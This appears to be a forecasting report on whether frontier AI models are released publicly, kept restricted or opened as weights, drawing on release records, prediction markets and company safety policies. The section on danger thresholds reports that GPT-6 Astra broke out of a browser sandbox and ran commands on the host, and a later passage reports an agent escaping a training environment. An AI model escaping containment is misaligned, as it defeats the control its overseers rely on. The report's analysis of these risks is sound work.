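OpenAI reversed the order of GPT-2's release with its Cyber models, releasing the general model first and then giving vetted defenders a version that refuses fewer requests. GPT-5.5, for example, reached software developers on 24 April, and Dataconomy (2026) reported on GPT-5.5-Cyber six days later. These pairs aren't strictly split releases. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, but OpenAI calls it "purpose-trained", so the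 two differ in more than their safeguards.

A restricted model can also be withdrawn before it is ever released to the public. OpenAI no longer admits new customers to GPT-5.5-Cyber and will remove it from its developer service on 1 February 2027. Unless something changes, the model will never have been public.

### What share opened, and how soon

To find the share of models that opened within 90 days, a forecaster should count only those announced at least 90 days ago, because newer models can't yet have missed the 90-day cutoff. This rule excludes Mythos 5.2 from every figure below and all the 2026 models from the one-year figures.

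"Flagships" are general-purpose models that were the developer's most capable at the time, which excludes DALL·E 2, Voice Engine and the Cyber models. "Cyber-related" includes GPT-5.6 because its hacking ability helped draw the government's attention.

| Reference class | What counts as opening | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | The same model | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
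| All models | A safeguarded version too | 8 of 13 (62%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Flagships | The same model | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Flagships | A safeguarded version too | 4 of 8 (50%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Cyber-related | The same model | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | No cases |
| Cyber-related | A safeguarded version too | 7 of 8 (88%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | No cases |

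The columns cover different models, so some of these shares fall as the period gets longer, which true event probabilities would not do. The one-year column includes only models from 2019 to 2024, while both models that opened within 30 days are from 2026.

Counting every model whose one-year outcome is already known would bias the share, because it would include the fast openings of 2026 but leave out the seven models from the same year that are still waiting. GPT-5.6 and Astra have already opened, so they would count as successes and raise the share to 4 of 7, or 57%. The share for all 14 models will be between 29%, if none of the seven waiting models opens within a year of its announcement, and 79%, if all of them do. Methods based on a hazard rate, the chance per day that a model opens, can use the incomplete waits without this bias.

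Individual decisions about how to classify a release also matter with so few cases. Treating Astra's single day as an ordinary rollout would remove it from the table and cut the 30-day share for all models from 15% to 8%. Counting the LLaMA leak as an opening would instead raise that share from 15% to 23%.

### Choosing the reference class

The 90-day share ranges from 15% to 100%, depending on which rows a forecaster counts and how they define opening. This is the reference-class problem, which arises because every new model belongs to many classes with different base rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but with only 14 models, the statistics become unreliable after very little narrowing.

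Most of the range comes from whether safeguarded versions count. When only the same model counts, the 90-day share varies from 15% to 25% across the three classes. For cyber-related models, counting safeguarded versions raises it from 25% to 100%. A forecaster should therefore settle what the question means by "the model" before choosing which past cases to include. Fable 5.2 doesn't count if the question is whether Mythos 5.2 itself will become generally available, but if any version of the underlying model qualifies, the answer was Yes on launch day.

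The 100% is also less impressive than it looks. In five of the eight cases, a safeguarded version was public from the start, so there was no wait. Only GPT-5.6, Astra and Mythos Preview launched without a public version, and the public waited 13 days, 1 day and 63 days respectively. The figure for Mythos Preview also depends on counting Fable 5 as its sibling, although Anthropic describes Fable 5 as sharing an underlying model with Mythos 5, a later model than the Preview.

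Those three waits are still much shorter than the earlier ones. Of the four models before 2026 that had no public version at launch, none opened within 90 days by the developer's choice. Better safeguards or stronger competition could explain the change. It could also be specific to hacking, since every restricted model from 2026 in the table is cyber-related and every earlier one raised a different concern. Because the year and the reason for restriction changed together, their effects can't be separated using the table. The recent waits are therefore weaker evidence about a restriction over, say, biological weapons, which has no close precedent.

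The cases aren't independent either. Anthropic made one decision about Mythos and has mostly repeated it since, and OpenAI's Cyber models follow a single policy. Counting the Mythos line once, the Cyber line once, and GPT-5.6 and Astra separately gives four decisions, two of which led to the same model opening within 90 days. This raises the share from 25% to 50%, but with even less data behind it.

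Of the eight cyber-related models, the only ones that have opened are the two whose developer promised at launch that they would. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would open within weeks and Astra within days, and both did. The other six came with no such promise. The pattern is probably real, because companies know their own plans. But it's easy to find a perfect dividing line among eight cases after seeing how they turned out, so this one doesn't justify a forecast of 0% or 100%.

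### How often developers restrict a flagship at all

All of these shares cover only models that began as restricted releases. Before an announcement, a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely the developer is to restrict the model at all, which requires counting models that went straight to the public as well.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced seven flagships from March to early September 2026: GPT-5.4, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 pair, GPT-5.6, the 5.1 pair and GPT-6 Astra. The table sorts them using the draft question from the previous section, which counts a split release as generally available if the safeguarded version is generally available.

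| When the question checks access | Generally available | Restricted | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch day | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 days later | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 days later | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The base rate for restricted access is 43% on launch day and 14% a month later. The closed model on day 7 is Fable 5, which was suspended at the time, and the restricted model on day 30 is Mythos Preview. Two later flagships also opened to the public on their first day. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans, and Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra became available to both paying ChatGPT users and software developers on 17 November. Neither model had been out for 30 days by 5 December.

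The sample is small, with seven models from two companies over half a year. It also includes one government intervention that removed a public model and another that delayed one, so the shares partly reflect an unusual summer in US policy.

### Models that nobody announced

These counts include only models that their developers chose to announce. If a company trains a model, decides it is too dangerous or too expensive to offer, and says nothing, outsiders can't count it. The data therefore can't provide a base rate for the closed tier.

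The public could easily have missed some of the known cases. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, and without the leak nobody else would have known. OpenAI kept Astra internal for at least part of August, and the public knew only because the company announced the delay. OpenAI had also developed Voice Engine in late 2022, more than a year before describing it publicly.

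Missing models make the shares too high for some purposes. If developers had secretly given five more models to a few partners and never opened them, the 90-day share for all models would drop from 2 of 13 (15%) to 2 of 18 (11%). The number of such models is unknown, and it isn't clear how to count them, since companies train many versions and some reappear later under another name.

Announced models may also differ from unannounced ones in how long they stay restricted. A company often has a reason to publicise a restricted model, such as attracting customers for the eventual product or giving defenders time to prepare. Both reasons suggest that it is already considering a wider release. A company with no such plans has less reason to mention the model.

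The draft question's 30-day period starts when a model is announced, so unannounced models fall outside it and the shares above apply directly. But those shares would be a poor guide for a question about whether a company's best internal model on a given date is available to anyone else.

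## Counting past open-weight releases

Whether a developer publishes the weights of its best model depends mostly on the developer and much less on the date. In April 2026, four developers launched major models in just over two weeks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark (8 April), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (23 April) as available only through a service. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April.

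### The record of ten developers

The table shows what ten developers have done with their leading models since January 2025. "At launch" means the weights came out together with the model.

| Developer | Leading models | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Fable 5.2 | Never |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Never, but it opened the weaker gpt-oss models |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Never, but it opens the smaller Gemma models |
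| xAI | Grok 4 | Not at launch, but it has opened older models |
| Amazon | Nova models, then Ergo | Never for Nova, at launch for Ergo |
| Meta | Llama 4, Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.2, Muse Wonder | At launch for Llama 4, 71 days later for Muse Spark 1.2, not at launch for the others |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Max, Qwen 3.6 Plus | At launch for Qwen3-235B only |
| Mistral | Medium 3, Large 3 | At launch for Large 3 only |
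| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3.1 Pro | At launch for K2.6, within five weeks for K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | R1, V3.2 | At launch |

Some developers in the "never" rows still publish weights, but not those of their best models. Google released the weights of Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, six weeks after it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, the month after it launched Grok 4. A question about whether Google will release "an open model" this year will therefore almost certainly resolve Yes, even though Google is almost certain not to open its best model.

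Of the ten, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google never open their best model, while DeepSeek and Moonshot always do. Pooling these five gives a base rate of 40%, which is badly wrong for each. If all five repeat their past behaviour, a forecaster who answers 40% every time gets 0.24 on the yes-or-no version of the Brier score, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50%. Answering 3% for the first three and 95% for the other two scores about 0.002.

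The count of models alone can't justify a figure as low as 3%. Anthropic has had about ten successive best models since February 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, and has released the weights of none of them. If each model had a 26% chance of being opened, all ten would still stay closed 5% of the time. But Anthropic applied one policy ten times rather than making ten separate decisions, so a forecaster needs the rate at which developers change policy.

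The record from January 2025 to early December 2026 covers ten developers, or about 19 developer-years. Amazon changed its policy once, publishing Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. Meta closed its best model in April 2026 and partly reversed that in the autumn. Alibaba and Mistral never had a single policy to change. That makes two or three changes, depending on whether Meta's partial reversal counts, or roughly 10% to 16% per developer per year. For a question lasting six months, the rate is about half that. Three events are too few for a precise estimate, and news about a particular company should change it a lot.

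### Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot

Meta built its reputation among developers on the open Llama models. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, which worried developers who had built projects on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*. On 5 August it launched Muse Spark 1.2, also without releasing the weights, and Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that Meta did not mention open source at that launch.

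Five days later Meta promised to open that model. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes an essay of 6,500 words, published the same day, in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for American open-source AI. A forecaster relying on Meta's two latest launches would have given open weights a low probability on 9 August and would have had to raise it on the 10th.

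Meta promised to open its August model within weeks, and it took 66 days. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced on 15 October that the model could be downloaded under a licence with some commercial limits. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the August model under a new name.

By 15 October, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reported that Meta launched a stronger family on 12 October. Meta can't have published the new family's weights by then, because Muse Spark 1.2 was the most capable open-weight model in the country. So "Will Meta open Muse Spark 1.2?" resolved Yes, but "Will Meta's best model on 15 October have open weights?" resolved No. The earlier draft question, which checks access 30 days after the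 announcement, would have counted Muse Spark 1.2 as generally available.

A forecast about policy can come true before either of these. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* predicted that a major lab would return to opening frontier models to win over the US administration. The prediction would count as correct if the lab committed to releasing a near-frontier model and tied it to American competitiveness. Meta's announcement of 10 August appears to qualify, although nobody could download the model until two months later.

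Alibaba's record depends on what "best" means. In July 2025 it published the weights of Qwen3-235B, and in September it launched the larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. If the best model is the newest and largest, Qwen3-Max counts as a closed-weight flagship. On Epoch AI's index, however, the open model scored 145.8 and Qwen3-Max 144.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, is a clearer case of a closed flagship, because it scored 149.1 and Epoch AI lists it as service-only.

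Alibaba then previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 19 July 2026. The investor Tunguz grouped it with that summer's open releases, but previewing a model doesn't release its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) sensibly has a separate category for models whose developers have promised weights but not yet released them.

Even Moonshot no longer always publishes a model's weights on the day it releases the model. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Under the 30-day rule, the model would count as open weights only if Moonshot announced it on or after 5 October.

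### How far open models are behind

Researchers compare the best open model with the best closed-weight one to estimate how capable open models will be, since a developer's release record can't show that. They measure the gap in benchmark points or in the time the open model took to catch up.

Epoch AI did both for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far, found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The lag averaged four months. To test significance, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous to open models, and requiring them to have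 the higher score outright raises the average to six months.

Kimi K2.6 illustrates both measures. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so the lag under the stricter test was five months. Kimi was 6.1 points behind the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, close to the period's average of 8.

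The lag in time also grows, by one day per day, until the next strong open model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, with no better open model available. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. A launch-day figure therefore makes the gap look smaller than an average over every day does.

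Different methods also make it hard to see a trend. A 2024 Epoch AI report, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was an average of three months for the period since January 2023. The two periods overlap, so much of the difference must come from the method. The latest estimate is four months, but that one-month rise is small compared with the two-month difference that comes from the choice of test.

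*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how a trend line can mislead. On one index, the gap between open and closed models had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka's figure for the gap on that day was 93 days. Dborin didn't believe the line either. Across 18 benchmarks, the average gap stayed flat at just under five months, because rapid catching up in coding had hidden slower progress elsewhere.

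The gap is wider for some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6-7 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on its test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. The leading labs also hold back some of their most capable models, so the comparison doesn't include them.

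### An equally good model, or the same model

Forecasting whether an open model will match today's best model takes different evidence from forecasting whether today's best model will itself become open. Any developer could release a matching model, but today's best model will become open only if its owner releases the weights or somebody steals them. The first outcome is at least as likely as the second, because opening today's best model would satisfy both.

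Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, led Raschka's comparison on 3 December with a score of 368. The open models Raschka lists were between 64 and 175 days behind at launch. If the same lags applied to Fable 5.2, an open model would match it between mid-January and early May 2027. It might take longer, because the lags describe whatever level each open model happened to reach, and Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, a forecaster could reasonably put the chance of a match by the end of 2027 above 80%. Given Anthropic's record, the chance that it publishes Fable 5.2's weights by then is a few percent at most.

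The difference matters most for restricted models such as Mythos 5. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 in tests on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 is still restricted, and a question about its access tier would resolve that way. But anyone has been able to download Kimi since November, so hacking ability of about the same level became public within five months of Mythos 5's launch in June.

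Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* is a direct market on the first kind of question. Traders bet on how far the leading open model of 2027 will lag behind the first closed-weight model with the same capabilities. In a May 2026 copy, the expected delay was 9.3 months, far above Epoch AI's four. A 26% chance of a delay longer than a year pulled up that average, and the median was six months, which agrees with Epoch AI's stricter test. Traders had bet only a few hundred units of play money, so the price is weak evidence.

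"As good as" also needs a definition, and training computation is a poor one. Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* asks when the public will be able to download a model trained with far more computation than GPT-4. In January 2025 the median of seven forecasters was August 2027. But the open model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of model ability, against 126 for the original GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with about a quarter as much computation as GPT-4.

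Benchmark scores also don't measure how much people use a model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that despite the excitement when DeepSeek's R1 came out, nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the lag between release dates from the time people take to switch to the open model, and a forecast about use should include both.

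### The forecasts on OpenAI's open-weight model

On 31 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2, so until that day a forecaster relying on its record would have given such a release a low probability.

Manifold already had a market on the timing. The table shows the probabilities from a 5 April copy of that market and the squared error of each.

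| Released before | Probability on 5 April 2025 | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 8% | No | 0.006 |
| 1 June | 62% | No | 0.384 |
| 1 July | 62% | No | 0.384 |
| 1 August | 79% | No | 0.624 |
| 1 September | 87% | Yes | 0.017 |
| 1 October | 86% | Yes | 0.020 |
| 1 November | 84% | Yes | 0.026 |
| 1 December | 84% | Yes | 0.026 |
| 1 January 2026 | 90% | Yes | 0.010 |

Traders correctly expected OpenAI to keep its promise but misjudged the timing. They put a 54% probability on a release in May and only 8% on August, when it happened. Some prices were also inconsistent, since a release by December was priced lower than a release by September. A trader could have bought Yes on December for 84 and No on September for 13, paying 97 for a pair certain to return at least 100.

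On 10 June Altman postponed the model from June to later in the summer, and on 11 July he delayed it again for more safety tests without giving a new date. A 12 July copy of Manifold's *What will be true of OpenAI’s open-weight model?* had July at 3%, August at 68% and the rest of the year at 29%. These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a delay into 2026. The same page showed another Manifold question, on whether OpenAI would release weights by the end of the year, at 84%.

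OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. Three days earlier, Manifold's market on a model above 8 billion parameters had stood at 97%.

The July market also covered the model's features. Traders gave a 96% chance that it would be a reasoning model and a 60% chance that it would have a permissive MIT or Apache licence, and both came true. They gave an 86% chance that it would read images, but gpt-oss handles only text. If it had read images, the release might not have counted on Polymarket, whose contract excluded such models. Accrue's *Will OpenAI release an open source model in 2025?* puts the trading on that contract at $315,000.

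On 18 July, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would have an open model in the top 35 of Chatbot Arena before October, which is much harder to achieve than a release alone. Its forecasters put the probability at 16%. This is consistent with Manifold's high figures, since a model can come out on time and rank 50th.

OpenAI still withheld the weights of its best models after releasing gpt-oss-120b. That model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, well below the 147.3 of o3, which OpenAI had been selling since April. Two days after gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI released GPT-5 without weights, and it scored 150.0. Another open model, Qwen3-235B, had already scored higher than gpt-oss-120b in July.

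### What one success can show about calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The 87% that Manifold traders gave to "before September" is weak evidence that the market is well calibrated, because on the same day they gave 79% to "before August", which failed. Someone choosing between the two contracts afterwards could make the market look good or bad.

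Scoring all nine contracts removes that choice. The average squared error was 0.166, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% on every contract. But a single release date settled all nine, so they are not independent tests. If OpenAI had released the model six days earlier, the "before August" contract would have resolved yes and the average would have dropped to about 0.10.

A single success also rewards overconfidence. When an event happens, it favours a forecaster who said 87% over one who said 50% by 1.74 to 1, and one who said 99% over the one who said 87% by 1.14 to 1, even if 99% was reckless. Only a failed prediction can reveal the overconfidence, and 99% predictions are meant to fail rarely. If a site's 87% predictions came true only 70% of the time, it would take about 30 independent questions to have an 80% chance of noticing, and there have not been that many about companies opening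 their weights.

### Theft and leaks

Weights can become public without the developer's consent, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was a 65% chance that someone would steal or leak a frontier lab's weights before 2030 (*Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…*), but only six people had forecast.

The 65% forecast covers every model from every frontier lab for five years, so the probability for a particular model is much lower. At a constant rate, 65% over five years is about 19% a year. Spread evenly over ten labs, that is roughly 2% per lab per year, and less than 0.2% for one lab in a 30-day window. An even spread is a crude assumption, because thieves will prefer the most valuable models and labs differ in their security.

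Even this figure is too high as a probability of open weights, because a thief may not publish anything. A government that stole a model for its hacking ability would have good reason to keep it secret, and the public might never hear of the theft. The Metaculus question could then resolve No although a theft had occurred, while if the theft did become known it would resolve Yes without anyone else getting access. The forecaster needs

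P(public weights through theft or leak) = P(theft or leak) × P(someone publishes the weights, if so).

A leak by a careless partner or an angry employee is more likely than espionage to end in a public download. Once the file is public, websites can make it harder to find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove models, which stops many casual users.

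A leaked model would count as open weights under the draft question. A writer who only wants to forecast the company's decision should add that unauthorised copies don't count.

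## Judging what the company will choose

A developer's past releases give a forecaster a starting probability. The forecaster then adjusts it for a new model by working out what the company would gain or lose in each access tier. The company's incentives often conflict, because the abilities that make a model valuable to customers can also make it dangerous.

### Danger thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a voluntary policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the protections it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too.

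GPT-6 Astra went through this process in 27 days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model earns that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began testing stronger safeguards.

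By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the rating. Astra had broken out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the computer itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough and launched the model two days later, limiting the most advanced hacking uses to approved testers.

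The highest danger rating therefore delayed Astra but didn't keep it closed. GPT-5.6 had the lower rating, but the public waited longer for it after its announcement because of a government request.

Anthropic's framework would have been a poor guide to its best-known restriction. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in sensitive jobs, and for automated research, but none for hacking, which was Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April. The changelog lists no hacking threshold added or dropped since a complete rewrite in February. Anthropic can be more cautious than its policy requires.

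For biology, the policy and the releases match better. The policy requires classifiers on models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, but it allows exemptions for trusted users. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, so it added the protections and sold the model to everyone the same day. The exemptions explain why biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos 5.2 while the public gets Fable 5.2.

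The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" with earlier warning thresholds. In August 2025, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached a warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company added safeguards and offered the model to anyone on its most expensive subscription.

In most of these cases, a dangerous ability led to a safeguarded public version, sometimes with a less restricted one for approved users. Restricted access is likelier when the safeguards aren't ready:

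P(restricted for safety) = P(tests find a dangerous ability) × P(safeguards are not ready at launch, if so).

A forecaster who puts these at 90% and 20% should answer 18%. Nearly all the best frontier models are now good at hacking, so the second number matters more. Companies publish some evidence about it, such as how often a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards.

The company itself decides when its safeguards are ready. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

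Companies also change their safety rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next danger level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to do the latter by itself. Five versions of the policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July. OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A forecaster should therefore check which version applies on the expected launch date.

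### Revenue and serving capacity

Revenue favours general availability, because a restricted model has few customers. A public price list can be a sign that a company plans a general release, since a handful of partners have little use for one. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a few partners on 26 June 2026, it published prices for all three sizes, from $1 to $5 per million input tokens. The models went on general sale 13 days later.

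A shortage of computing power makes restricted access more likely, at least for a while. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised a much faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, starting in July with selected customers while it added capacity. The restriction applied only to the fast service, so it wouldn't change the answer to a question about who can use GPT-5.6. Usage caps, waitlists and price rises on a company's other models are better signs that a shortage might delay its next one.

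Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing needed to run them. OpenAI later began similar monitoring of the public version of Astra whenever it uses tools. If a company needs more chips to run a dangerous model safely, its safety and capacity reasons for a delay overlap.

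### Pressure from rivals

Competition usually favours an earlier and wider release. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. Anthropic gave a related reason for its February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

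It is hard to tell how much rivals' launches affect a company's decisions. According to Axios, Astra came out in the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models. OpenAI may have hurried, but frontier labs launch so often that some launches will fall in the same week by chance. OpenAI has also accepted delays. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

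In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay some models depending on what its competitors have. The promises apply to models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own are weaker, so a single such competitor without strong protections would release it from this second promise.

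### Fear of distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It takes large numbers of answers, so a developer that fears distillation by rivals has a reason to restrict who can open an account, or to bar whole countries. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority owners in countries where it doesn't sell, including China, partly because of distillation, but it kept selling to everyone else. Identity checks, ownership rules and hidden reasoning text are signs that a developer is worried about distillation.

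Fear of distillation is a weak explanation for the restrictions on Mythos 5 and its successors. A rival would mainly want to copy coding and reasoning skills, and Anthropic sells those to anyone through Fable while withholding help with hacking and biology. Fear of distillation fits Mythos Preview better, because that model had no public counterpart for its first two months, but Anthropic said it restricted the model because of hacking.

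Companies guard their methods as well as their models' answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders trying to judge what a company has in-house will often lack the best evidence.

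### Winning developers with open weights

State of AI lists several reasons to publish weights. Developers build tools around models they can download, other countries may adopt a company's technical standards, and the US government has described open models as strategically valuable. But a company that publishes its weights gives up part of its lead over competitors.

That cost is smaller if the company gives away a weaker model. The gpt-oss models of August 2025 performed close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI already sold, but well below its best models. A forecaster should therefore look at the revenue the company would lose if anyone could run the model. A company with no closed product has less to lose. Reflection AI, a start-up that presents itself as America's open frontier lab, raised $2 billion in October 2025. The funding makes its plan more credible, but it still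 has to train a good model.

### Keeping a model for research

A model that speeds up AI research is valuable to its maker even if nobody else can use it, which favours the closed tier. This value is growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

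Companies rarely confirm that they have models in the closed tier, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did in late 2026. OpenAI published data on an unreleased model in November. On 4 December Anthropic published charts that included three internal models, dated August, September and November. None was public, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

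They don't prove that either company plans to keep a model to itself. Every model is closed while its developer tests it, and Astra was closed for at least most of August. The November models could be the next products. The August model is more likely to stay closed, because Anthropic has released two newer generations since then, but it may have been an experiment that Anthropic never meant to sell.

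Anthropic's policy could provide a clearer sign. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. An analysis published without a product launch would be strong evidence of a closed model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes internal use as a separate stage with its own safeguards, so OpenAI's staff can start using a model before it is ready for customers.

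### Caution, marketing or a shortage of chips

When a company withholds a model and calls it dangerous, some people believe the company, while others suspect it wants attention or lacks the chips to serve everyone. These explanations lead to different forecasts.

| What to check | Caution | Marketing | Shortage of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company withholds | Dangerous abilities | Whatever sounds impressive | Heavy use of any kind |
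| Who gets access first | Defenders and safety testers | Famous customers | Customers who pay the most |
| What outside tests find | A real danger | Little that is new | Either |
| When access widens | After safeguards improve | When it helps sales or fundraising | When new capacity arrives |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are evidence against a shortage of chips. They share an underlying model, so they should need about the same computing power to run, apart from the extra classifiers on Fable. A company without enough chips for Mythos 5 could hardly have offered Fable 5 to everyone. This argument doesn't cover Mythos Preview, which nobody outside the programme could use in any version. Anthropic offered its partners free usage, which would be odd if chips were very short, although about 50 organisations still use less than the whole public would.

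In December Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, some far less. 机器之心 reports that people had assumed more. This slightly weakens the case for a shortage, but the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how much is needed to serve it to millions of people.

Marketing is harder to rule out. Mythos Preview found real flaws in widely used software, which the software's maintainers could check. But a real danger can also be good advertising, and Anthropic's launch partners included some of the best-known companies in the world. The release of the model's public successor is consistent with both caution and marketing, since it came with new safeguards and just after Anthropic filed to go public.

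Better evidence of the motive would come from times when computing supply and safety conditions change separately. If a company gets a lot of new computing power and lifts the usage caps on its other models, but keeps one model restricted, a chip shortage isn't the reason. If it opens a restricted model without changing the safeguards, and no outside test has eased the original concern, caution looks less likely to have been the reason. The motive matters to a forecast mainly because it suggests what would end the restriction.

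### The proposed capability limits

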